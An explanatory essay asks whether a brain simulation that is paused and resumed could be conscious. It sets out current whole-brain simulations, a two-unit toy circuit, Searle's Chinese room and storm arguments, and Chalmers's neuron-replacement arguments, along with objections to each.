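# Could a simulated brain that runs only intermittently be conscious?

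## What it means to simulate a brain and to run it with pauses

A brain simulation is a computer program that stores the state of many nerve cells as numbers and repeatedly calculates the next state from the current one. Neuroscientists write such programs to study how brains work. Philosophers ask whether a program that tracked a whole human brain in enough detail would produce someone who has experiences, or only a very good description of such a person. An operator can also pause the program between two steps, for a second or a century, and then resume it from exactly the state in which it stopped. If the simulated brain does have experiences, it is not obvious how such a pause would affect them.

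Consciousness here means having experiences. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a conscious system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to conscious computers, gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as typical cases. Many writers call consciousness in this sense "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from intelligence or the ability to talk about oneself. The subject is the one who has the experiences.

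A simulation is a process whose states track those of another process under some interpretation. A climate program simulates a storm because meteorologists read some of its numbers as pressure and others as wind speed. Kanai and Ma (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that this relation depends on the reader's conventions. To instantiate something is to be a real case of it. The climate program doesn't instantiate a storm, since it produces no wind or rain, but a program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. Much of the dispute is about whether simulating a brain produces experience, as simulating a calculator produces addition, or only represents it, as simulating a storm represents rain.

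For a physical system to implement a computation, or carry it out, its physical states must, roughly, follow one another as the computation requires, and must do so for other inputs too. How strict the match has to be is disputed.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever plays that role. For a functionalist, pain is the state that bodily damage tends to cause and that in turn tends to cause wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Nerve cells happen to play that role in humans. Computational functionalism makes the more specific claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues explain that this claim is separate from the question of whether a digital computer could be conscious. Someone can accept that computation is what matters but think it has to be analog, which rules out digital machines. Someone can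 also reject computational functionalism and still accept that a digital machine could be conscious if its hardware has the right architecture.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which need only match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is missing from the diary, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or find nothing. An emulation is still a simulation in the wider sense of the word, and it is the interesting case because the philosophical arguments mostly grant that the model has the inner workings right.

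### Brain simulations today

No existing model comes near that for a human brain. In the simplest models, a neuron is little more than a number that decays over time and rises when signals arrive. When the number passes a threshold, the neuron spikes and the number drops back. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran such a model of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system on one programmable chip. The model has 166,700 neurons, wired according to a connectome (a map of the connections in a real animal), and one simulated second took about 0.87 seconds to compute. Earlier software needed 4.4 to 14 seconds for a fly brain of about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran a much more detailed model of a mouse's entire cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly 10 million neurons and hundreds of interacting compartments in each. A simulated second took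 at most 32 seconds, co-author Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, needed about 15 seconds per simulated second for 4.13 million simpler neurons representing the visual areas of a macaque. At human scale, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Nobody has shown that any of these models is conscious.

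The neuron counts make the models seem somewhat more complete than they are. Feng and colleagues derived their wiring from brain scans, which do not show individual synapses. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. So the Shenzhen run has as many neurons as a person but is not a model of any person's brain. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the mouse model lacks plasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself), the effects of neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input. Ye's simulated fly cannot learn either, since its connection strengths never change. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who grants that simulations can reach the size of a brain but adds that "we can't make simulations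 of the brain".

It is also not entirely clear what "tracking" a brain requires. Ye compared two versions of the same fly model that differed only in how they stored each neuron's state. Only about 42% of individual spikes matched exactly, but the population's overall activity was almost the same, with correlations above 0.99. Whether the second version tracks the first therefore depends on whether individual spikes have to match. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

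Computing times are more relevant to pauses than neuron counts are. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a small patch of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cites a much slower simulation, a detailed model of part of the rat's cortex that takes about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity, or about 860 seconds per simulated second. Relative to real time, the first simulation is nearly 20,000 times faster than the second. As long as a simulation doesn't have to stay in step with anything outside the computer, its speed doesn't affect the numbers it computes.

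Even an uninterrupted run contains small gaps. Ye's chip advances the simulated fly by a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and within each step it updates the neurons in about 4,000 batches of 42. The chip therefore leaves most neurons idle at any moment, although in the model they all change together. A pause, in which the machine keeps the simulation's state but does not update it, is in this respect a longer gap of the same kind. The roboticist Hans Moravec held that an inhabitant of a simulation could not notice whether the simulation ran intermittently.

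### A circuit with two units

A brain is too big to reason about part by part, so it helps to have something tiny at hand. Take two units, A and B, each of them either on (1) or off (0), and one input line. At each step, A comes on if the input is on or if B was on. B takes the value that A had before the step. In symbols, with a prime for the new value:

A′ = input OR B

B′ = A

Writing the state as (A, B), these rules give a complete table of what happens next.

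| State now | Next state without input | Next state with input |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |

If the circuit starts at (1,0) and the input stays off, it alternates between (1,0) and (0,1) forever. If the input comes on at the first step, the circuit goes to (1,1) instead and stays there, whatever the input does afterwards. The same pulse one step later would make no difference, because B would already be on and A would come on anyway. Hardly anyone would say that this circuit has experiences. It is useful as an example because we can see all of it at once and it can take several physical forms.

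A printed copy of the table contains the right answer for every combination of state and input, including those that never come up. But nothing on the paper changes, and no mark causes any other mark. A reader with a pencil can work out the circuit's history from it, but the reader's brain and hand do the computing.

Now suppose the circuit is run as a program. Two memory cells in a computer hold the values of A and B as voltages, and at every tick the processor reads the cells and the input and writes the new values. In this program, the voltage in cell B is part of what causes the next voltage in cell A. If B is forced on while the circuit is at (1,0), the circuit locks into (1,1). If the processor updates one unit at a time, it must save A's old value before overwriting it. Otherwise B would copy the new value, and (1,0) would go to (0,0) and stay there. A program that updates the units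 one after another can thus carry out a rule on which they change together, but it needs extra steps that are not part of the rule.

If we stop this program after its first step, the cells hold (0,1) and neither voltage is changing the other. In that respect the machine resembles the sheet of paper, but restarting its clock would produce the next state, (1,0), without a reader. "Paused" covers at least two physical situations. If only the clock has stopped, the wiring that would carry out the next step is still in place around the two charged cells. If the operator has copied the two digits to a disk and switched the computer off, the state survives as a pattern on the disk, which this computer or another must load before the program can continue.

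The last form is a recording. The undisturbed run is logged as (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) and so on, and a player reads the log and sets two cells to each entry in turn. These cells go through the same values as the running program, and can do so at the same times, but the values have different causes. At the second step, A comes on in the program because B was on, whereas A comes on in the player because the log has a 1 in that place. If the input is turned on at the first step, the program goes to (1,1), but the player still goes to (0,1). If one of the player's cells is forced to another value, the next entry overwrites it.

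So the program and the replay can agree on everything that actually happens and still differ in their counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the input or the state had been different. Kanai and Ma make the same point with a similar circuit, in which one unit uses "exclusive or", and they add two intermediate cases. One is an unfolded copy with a separate part for each unit at each moment, so that nothing feeds back into itself. The other is a machine that stores the right output for every possible sequence of inputs. Unlike the replay, both give correct outputs for inputs that never occurred, though the unfolded copy does so only up to a fixed length. But neither the unfolded copy nor the storage machine has a lasting part that does B's job from one step to the next and that someone could alter to see the effects. Systems can therefore give the same outputs and still differ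 considerably in their causal organisation. Whether consciousness depends on that organisation is a separate question, and Kanai and Ma argue only about what follows if it does.

### Three questions in one

Suppose someone says of a paused emulation of a woman's brain that she is only asleep. The speaker is assuming that there is someone there, that she is having no experiences during the pause, and that she is the one who will wake up when the program restarts. These are three separate assumptions, though people often make them together.

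The question of whether a simulated brain can be conscious at all concerns what kind of thing a simulation is, and it would arise even if simulations never paused. Someone who believes that experience needs living tissue will answer no, even for an accurate simulation that runs without pauses.

Someone may be sure that a running emulation is conscious and still not know whether the printed table, the halted machine or the recording is. Another question is whether running the emulation very slowly, or with long gaps, would change the experience. Functionalism alone does not obviously settle this question of timing, since the definition of a computation usually specifies the order of its states but not how long they take. Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections, and they list physical time separately from the worry that computation depends on counterfactuals and consciousness does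 not.

Does the same subject persist across a pause? Even if there is experience before and after it, one subject could have ended and another begun with all of the first one's memories. The toy circuit shows why inspecting the later states can't settle this. Stopped at (0,1) and restarted, it goes to (1,0), exactly as it would have done without the stop. If the operator loads the saved digits into two machines, both go to (1,0), and each has an equal claim to be continuing the original run. Unlike the question about running, this one does not depend on computers. It would also arise for a living brain that had stopped completely and started again, so someone who denies that any simulation could be conscious may still have to answer it.

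## Searle's case that a simulated brain would not be conscious

The American philosopher John Searle held that a simulated brain would have no experiences. In an interview, Almond (2009) asked him about a computer that simulates a scanned human brain. Searle replied that even a simulation detailed down to subatomic particles would model a conscious brain without being one. He agreed that a machine without any mental life could in principle behave exactly like a person. Almond imagined the simulation shouting that it really existed and begging not to be turned off, but for Searle such behaviour does not imply a mind. If he is right, pausing the simulation does not interrupt anyone's experience.

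The argument behind this answer is almost thirty years older than the interview. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked "strong AI", his name for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His paper is mainly about understanding, and more generally about intentionality, the feature that makes a mental state be about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Extending the argument to consciousness takes further steps.

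### The Chinese room and the water pipes

Searle's first target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't say so.

Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, he is receiving stories and questions and returning answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing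 either.

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested to Searle that the trouble with Schank's program was that it did not resemble a brain. In their objection, known as the brain simulator reply, the program instead simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. The simulation might even run as many programs in parallel, since brains presumably work that way. Anyone who denies that this machine understands Chinese would seem to have to deny that the speaker does, because the two go through the same steps at the level of the synapses.

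Searle found this reply odd coming from believers in AI, since he had thought the whole idea of AI was that one could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He answered by changing the thought experiment so that the man operates a large set of water pipes with valves. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in an English rule book which valves to open and shut. Each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end.

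For the two-unit circuit, the man would need only two valves, A and B. Suppose A is open and B is shut, which is the state (1,0), and there is no input. He finds (1,0) in his table, reads off (0,1), shuts A and opens B. For a brain, he would do the same with far more valves. If there were 100 trillion, one for each synapse in the Shenzhen simulation, setting each valve once at a rate of one per second would take him over three million years.

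Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes in this system understand Chinese. He said the brain simulator copies "the wrong things about the brain". It copies the formal structure of the firings, meaning the order in which they occur, but leaves out the causal properties that enable a brain to produce mental states.

In Searle's example, the man opens each valve after reading a rule, so the water in one pipe does not open the next valve. One could instead build a rig in which pressure in one pipe pushes open the valve of the next, much as signals at a synapse help to make the next neuron fire. This rig would need no man, and its parts would affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. Searle would still have denied that it could think, since he listed water pipes, along with stones, toilet paper and wind, as "the wrong kind of stuff". But he could no longer cite the man's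 report of understanding nothing. He would have to rely on our sense that plumbing could not possibly think, which is much weaker evidence.

### The argument in steps

Put as premises and conclusions, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To run a program is to carry out operations that depend only on the form of the elements involved, such as the shapes of symbols.
2. For any program, something could carry out those operations and understand nothing. The man in the room and the water pipes are the supporting cases.
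3. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding (from 1 and 2).
4. Brains do produce understanding, and they do it through their causal features. Searle treats this as an empirical fact.
5. So brains do not produce understanding merely by running a program, and anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to theirs (from 3 and 4).
6. A simulation of neuron firings is one more program, so running it is not enough by itself either (from 3).

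Most of the dispute is about premise 2, but accepting that premise isn't enough to reach a conclusion about consciousness. Searle later held that all mental phenomena are actually or potentially conscious, according to a review of his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in The New York Review of Books. This would mean that understanding requires at least the possibility of consciousness. It wouldn't mean that a system without understanding lacks consciousness, since a creature that understands nothing might still feel pain.

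So we have to apply the argument to experience instead of understanding. Suppose the pipes copy the brain of a woman with toothache. The man feels no toothache as he turns the valves, and few people would say the pipes feel one. If neither does, carrying out the formal pattern of a toothache is not enough for having one. Searle clearly meant the argument to cover experience, since he wrote that confusing simulation with duplication is the same mistake for pain and love as for thought.

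The words "by itself" also limit the conclusion. Searle told Almond that a machine might be computing and might also be thinking for some other reason. A computer that simulates a brain might, for instance, be conscious because of what its electronics do. To conclude that a simulated brain on ordinary hardware would definitely not be conscious, Searle needs a further premise, that such hardware lacks the relevant causal powers. The water-pipe example can't establish this about silicon chips, and it is hard to see what could until somebody knows which powers are relevant.

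### What Searle grants to machines

Searle's own view is called biological naturalism. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he writes that lower-level neurobiological processes cause conscious states, which are themselves higher-level features of the brain. On this view, consciousness is a biological phenomenon, like digestion.

Searle thought that something other than a living brain could be conscious. Asked whether a machine could think, he answered that it obviously could, since we are such machines. An artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He allowed that other chemical principles might also work, and that Martians might have minds although their brains were made of different stuff. He thought only research could settle this, just as only research could settle whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He told Almond that we can build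 an artificial heart that pumps blood without using living tissue, and that nothing in principle prevents us from building an artificial brain that causes consciousness. He denied only that running the right program would be enough to cause it.

In a 1997 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher David Chalmers complained that the causal powers Searle required turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness, which he called "true, but trivial". He thought the real question was which properties of the brain give it those powers. Searle replied, in part, that when an anaesthetic or a blow to the head interferes with certain brain processes, the patient becomes unconscious, and when some of those processes start up again, the patient comes round.

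This is good evidence that consciousness depends on what the brain is doing. It doesn't help much in choosing between Searle and the functionalists, because an anaesthetic changes both the brain's chemistry and the pattern in which its neurons affect one another, so both sides would expect the patient to lose consciousness. Searle expected an explanation of consciousness to begin with things like synapses, peptides and ion channels. He allowed that scientists might later find more general principles that abstract away from the biology, but he didn't say how far the abstraction could go. Chalmers thinks it goes all the way to functional organisation, and argues for this by imagining chips that replace neurons one at a time.

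### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The man is only one component, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese. In the plumbing version, the system is the man and the pipes.

Searle could hardly believe anyone would say that a man doesn't understand Chinese but the man plus some bits of paper does. He also argued against it. Suppose the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does everything in his head, so that he can leave the room and work outdoors. In the same way, he could memorise the plan of the pipes and imagine all the firings. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle concluded, it doesn't understand Chinese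 either.

The last step doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a lamp can be portable even though the house it is in isn't. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man, by memorising the program, now contains a second mind that he can't access. Almond put this to Searle in the interview. If you ask the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no, but if you ask him in Chinese, he says yes in Chinese. If you ask him which political party he prefers, he might even name one in English and a different one in Chinese.

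Searle called this a desperate manoeuvre. He said that the supposed Chinese speaker, like the man, has only symbols and rules, and no way to attach meaning to the symbols. But Searle's evidence that symbols and rules are not enough was the man's failure to understand. That failure is evidence about the man, and whether it is also evidence about a second mind is the point in dispute. It also seems unwise to put much trust in our intuitions about a man who can keep 100 trillion connections in his head, since he would be unlike anyone we have ever met.

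Searle's argument is stronger when he asks for a positive reason to believe in the second mind. He argued that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were reason enough, we would have to say that stomachs understand things too, since at some level of description a stomach takes in information, processes it and gives something out. This is a fair objection to a careless version of the systems reply. Defenders of a brain simulation have a better answer, because the simulation, unlike a stomach, copies the organisation of something that understands Chinese. Searle disputes that organisation is the right thing to copy. So the systems reply shows that his thought experiment leaves open whether the whole system understands or feels anything, but it doesn't show that the system does.

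Searle thought that giving the simulated brain a robot body would make little difference. He considered a robot with a computer in its skull, programmed with all the synapses of a human brain, that behaved indistinguishably from a person. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to this robot if we knew nothing more about it. But he thought that once we learned a formal program accounted for everything it did, we would stop doing so and regard it as an ingenious dummy. A functionalist will not accept this, since learning how something works need not be a reason to think it has no mind. We may one day have a complete account of how neurons produce human behaviour, and we would not conclude from it that humans have no minds.

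### The simulated storm

Searle also had a much shorter argument. Nobody supposes that a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched, so he saw no reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. Nor does simulating lactation or photosynthesis produce milk or sugar. He told Almond that a simulation of digestion, even if correct down to every molecule, would not digest a pizza. Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* (2026) quotes a passage from Searle's book *Consciousness and Language* that applies the comparison directly to consciousness.

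On a modest reading, the storm comparison illustrates that a simulation need not have every property of its target. Reichert thinks the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who favours a biological account of consciousness, uses the comparison this way. The point is true, but a functionalist can accept it. A simulated brain doesn't weigh 1.4 kilograms or contain blood, but nothing follows from this about whether it has experiences.

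Some simulations do have the property they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and a 2009 post on the blog Conscious Entities points out that a letter written on a computer is a real letter, even if nobody ever prints it. The comparison with the storm therefore shows only that some simulations lack the property they simulate. If all of them did, that would settle the matter, but the calculator and the letter are counterexamples. Searle's case also needs the premise that consciousness is more like rain than like addition, and the storm comparison gives no reason to accept it.

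Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description to explain the difference between storms and calculators. One can describe a system by what it computes, the algorithm it uses, or its physical implementation. Each step up from the physical level leaves out more detail. In the two-unit circuit, for instance, memory cells at 4.9 and 5.0 volts might both count as 1, and in the plumbing version an open valve also counts as 1.

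Let *s* be a complete physical description of a running system, including how it would respond to other inputs, and let *g*(*s*) be the description of the algorithm that remains when we drop the physical detail. Many different systems share the same *g*(*s*). Computational functionalism then amounts to a simple conditional:

If *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′), then *s* and *s*′ do not differ in consciousness.

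A good simulation keeps *g*(*s*) while changing *s*. It therefore preserves anything that *g*(*s*) determines, such as which sum a calculator works out, but it can lose whatever depends on the rest of *s*, such as the water in a storm. Searle believes that consciousness depends on the rest of *s*. He may be right, but Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the simulation argument only assumes this. Reichert, who credits the calculator example to Chandaria, adds that anyone who takes it for granted that a sufficiently detailed brain simulation is conscious is also assuming what was in question.

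Reichert also corrects a misunderstanding about what functionalists believe. They do not think that a computer becomes conscious by being a simulation of something conscious. Take a weight on a spring and a pendulum that makes small swings. The same equation describes both:

*x*″ = −*ω*²*x*

Here *x* is the position of the weight or the angle of the pendulum, *x*″ is its acceleration, and *ω* sets how fast it oscillates. A computer that solves this equation can simulate either, and nothing in the machine determines which one it is simulating. This doesn't matter to a computational functionalist, who cares whether the brain and the computer carry out the same computation. Calling one a simulation of the other is only a way of explaining why they might.

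### What a defender of Searle can still reply

The counterexamples to the strong reading, letters and calculations, seem to depend on people who read or use them. Searle told Almond that when his pocket calculator prints 2, only a series of electrical changes happens in the device itself, and that these count as addition only relative to an interpreter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar attitude as part of weak AI, on which a computer's seeming calculation is only "as-if" calculation. A defender can therefore say that a simulated calculator really adds only in the sense that any calculator does, which is that people treat it as adding. Pain, however, does not depend on anyone interpreting the sufferer as being in pain.

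But I think neither side should end the argument here, because even if addition depends on an interpreter, some features of a running program plausibly don't.

When a pulse locks the two-unit circuit into (1,1), the voltages stay high whether or not anyone interprets them as ones. A functionalist can appeal to causal patterns like this without relying on addition.

The defender can also give up the strong reading and treat the storm only as a guide to what to expect. Digestion, lactation and photosynthesis all depend on particular physical mechanisms, and simulating them doesn't produce their effects. As Searle pointed out in The New York Review of Books, the only systems we know to be conscious are animals with certain kinds of nervous system. Consciousness would probably follow the usual pattern, and anyone who claims it is an exception should give a reason. This argument is more reasonable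 than the strong reading, and the calculator doesn't refute it. Its strength depends on how confidently we can group consciousness with digestion, because brains also do arithmetic and remember telephone numbers, and machines without living tissue can at least produce the same results.

A commenter on Conscious Entities defends Searle more directly by saying that consciousness is a physical phenomenon and that logical processes cannot generate physical phenomena. But a computer running a program is a physical object whose currents cause other currents, even though the program, as mathematics, can't generate anything. Searle granted that a running program has one causal power, which is to produce the next stage of the formalism, but he thought this was far too little for a mind. For a functionalist, a great many such steps, organised as they are in a brain, may be all that a mind requires.

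A functionalist would point out that an artificial heart counts as a heart because it pumps blood, whatever its material, while Searle would point out that a simulated heart pumps no blood. We can tell these cases apart because we know what hearts do. But Searle acknowledged to Almond that we don't know how the brain causes consciousness, and so don't know how far the mechanism depends on a specific type of biological base.

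## The functionalist case that the right simulation would be conscious

Functionalists think that the brain's material matters only because it makes the brain's parts affect one another in a certain pattern, so chips or water pipes that affected one another in the same pattern would support the same experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, calls this the principle of organisational invariance. He argues for it by considering what a person would experience if their neurons were swapped for chips, a few at a time. The further step from those chips to a program on an ordinary computer is easier to doubt.

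### What has to stay the same

Chalmers describes a system's organisation by listing its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the input. Further rules determine the output. For the two-unit circuit, the full description consists of two components, two states for each, and two rules, with no mention of voltages or valves.

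A brain's organisation can be described at several levels of detail. If each hemisphere is treated as a single component, people with very different minds might have the same organisation. Chalmers therefore requires a level detailed enough to determine how the person is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of single neurons is probably sufficient. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because a sleeping twin doesn't share his waking brother's experiences.

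Having the same organisation requires much more than behaving in the same way. Searle cited Guillain-Barré syndrome as a counterexample to Chalmers, because it can leave people conscious but so paralysed that they behave exactly like someone unconscious. Chalmers replied that these patients are organised differently from an unconscious person, because a great deal goes on inside their heads that does not go on in an unconscious person's.

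His functionalism is weaker than the usual kind, which holds that pain simply is a state with a certain causal role. He finds it conceivable that a being could have the whole organisation and feel nothing, but he thinks a law of nature connects this organisation to feeling, so that this never happens in the actual world. That view is strong enough for deciding whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

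### Replacing neurons one at a time

Several philosophers used neuron-replacement arguments before Chalmers did. Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985) answers Searle's denial that a brain simulator would be conscious. Cuda's simulator is a device in which non-biological hardware plays the role of each neuron, whereas Searle's original target was a program, which need not have a separate working part for every neuron.

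Chalmers sets out to refute the idea that a silicon copy of his brain, called Robot, could have exactly his organisation but no experiences. He starts by supposing that it does. We can then imagine a series of cases between him and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and convert its responses back. In the next, a chip also replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The silicon region grows in this way until no neurons are left. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, also contribute to the processing, chips replace them as well. Each chip must be built to respond as its neuron would to any possible input, including inputs that never arrive. If it is, the organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout the series.

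Chalmers is conscious and Robot, by assumption, is not, so experience must disappear somewhere between them. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron among some 86 billion would make the difference between rich experience and none, and a surgeon could turn someone's consciousness on and off by switching between that neuron and its replacement. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Even where a small change in one quantity has a large effect on another, smaller changes have intermediate effects.

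Otherwise experience has to fade. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, among shouting fans and players in bright red and yellow. Joe, a system about halfway to Robot, is in the same situation. He sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees red, hears a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge. Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, so he still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise and his head. He is rational and attentive, but wrong about everything he is experiencing. When a person falls asleep, by contrast, their abilities and judgements fade along with their experience. Chalmers concludes that experience would not fade during the replacement, and so Robot would be conscious.

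Searle had described the halfway stage differently in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. As silicon replaces more of his brain, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. He is right about his experience but has lost control of his behaviour. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's head could be the horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they do when someone calmly looks at a red object, and Searle presumably didn't think that the chips were having the thought on their own. Searle could answer that part of the head's material has changed. But that change would have to turn calm thoughts about a red object into thoughts about going blind without altering any of the firing, and it is hard to see why it would produce those thoughts in particular.

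### Switching between neurons and silicon

The fading argument supports only the claim that Robot has experiences of some kind. Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the systems between them might see something in between. None of these systems would be badly mistaken, since each could still experience as many differences between colours as it claimed to. Chalmers has a separate argument against this possibility, about "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks).

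Suppose, then, that Chalmers sees red and Robot sees blue. We can imagine a series of cases between them in which 10% of the brain is silicon, then 20%, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighbours in this series must have noticeably different experiences. Now suppose we build a silicon version of the part in which these neighbours differ, and install it in Chalmers's head next to the neurons that do the same job. A switch connects one circuit or the other to the rest of his brain.

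If he flips the switch while looking at an apple, it should go from looking red to looking blue, and flipping it again should reverse the change. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals either way, so however closely he is watching, he won't hesitate, look surprised or judge that anything has happened. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe. He adds that if such unnoticed changes were possible, they might be happening to all of us, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job.

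Chalmers admits some gaps in the argument. It doesn't rule out differences between two shades that are too slight to notice. If the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who wouldn't notice a change. The argument also doesn't apply directly to a system that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because a circuit from one wouldn't work properly in the other. We can still run the test on a copy adjusted to the right speed, so the only open question is whether changing the speed could itself change experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could change experience when nothing else could.

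He also suggests that someone could in principle carry out the switching experiment, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But as he says, we already know that the subject would report no change. Someone who thinks the experience does change would predict the same report, so the experiment would not help decide between the two views.

### Whether judgements could stay the same without the experience

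Both arguments depend on the claim that a rational, attentive person can't be hugely wrong about his own experience. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers regards their reasoning as impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

But all the familiar evidence for this claim comes from people whose brains are made entirely of living cells. Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience will not trust Robot's reports, and it isn't obvious why they should trust Joe's, since the same organisation guarantees both. Memory is also a problem for the switching case. To notice that the apple has changed colour, a person has to compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. If the silicon circuit also affects how the remembered colour seems, the two will match, and the person will notice nothing even though their experience has changed.

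Chalmers offers his arguments as showing what is plausible, not as proof. One can reject his principle by accepting that a healthy mind's judgements about its experience may not match that experience at all. That is hard to believe, though someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious may be willing to do so.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen proposes a way to resist the argument without accepting that Joe could clearly see pink while claiming to see red. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, so that some systems are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. He also assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic, which means roughly that its parts support experience only together. Replacement might then take a person from full consciousness to a borderline state without any stage of definite but faint experience. Mogensen acknowledges that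 both assumptions are controversial and claims only to have found important weaknesses in the argument.

### Whether a chip could match a neuron

Neuron replacement also requires a part that does everything a neuron does that matters for experience. Engineers have reproduced some of these functions. *Duplicating the Brain* describes a 1991 analog circuit by Mahowald and Douglas that responds to an input current with the same spiking pattern as a cortical neuron.

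In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a Google DeepMind paper, Lerchner (2026) objects that a chip that matches only a neuron's electrical firing leaves out most of what the neuron is. A neuron is a living cell with a metabolism, and it is part of a chemical and hormonal network that runs through the body. He compares the chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a real heart does, so patients often have subtle health problems. In his view, the loss of experience in Chalmers's story is no mystery, because the surgeon has removed the living material that experience needs. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* makes a similar objection. It quotes the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who calls switch-like models of nerve cells "cartoon neurons" and points out that even a single-celled paramecium can swim and learn.

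Chalmers, too, would count some of what a firing-only chip leaves out as organisation. If a hormone changes how readily a neuron fires, or a neuron releases a chemical that affects its neighbours, a proper replacement has to reproduce those effects. His transducers therefore handle chemicals as well as voltages. Perhaps no chip could do all this. Chalmers replies that there would then be no silicon copy with the brain's organisation, and so no counterexample to his principle. This protects the principle, but we then couldn't use it to determine whether any machine we could build would be conscious.

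The real disagreement is about whether experience needs metabolism that makes no difference to what the other parts do. Lerchner thinks it does. But he can't answer Chalmers's question by saying that the surgeon has removed this metabolism, because halfway through the operation half of it remains. The patient's experience may have faded without his noticing, it may have vanished when the surgeon reached one particular neuron, or he may be somewhere in Mogensen's grey area. Lerchner also argues more generally that computation exists only for someone who interprets it, and this argument does not depend on what neurons are like.

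### From a nation to a single processor

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a crowd of people with walkie-talkies doing the work of a brain's neurons. In the best-known version the crowd is the population of China. If organisation is all that matters for consciousness, the nation as a whole should have the experiences of the person whose brain it copies. Block found this conclusion bizarre.

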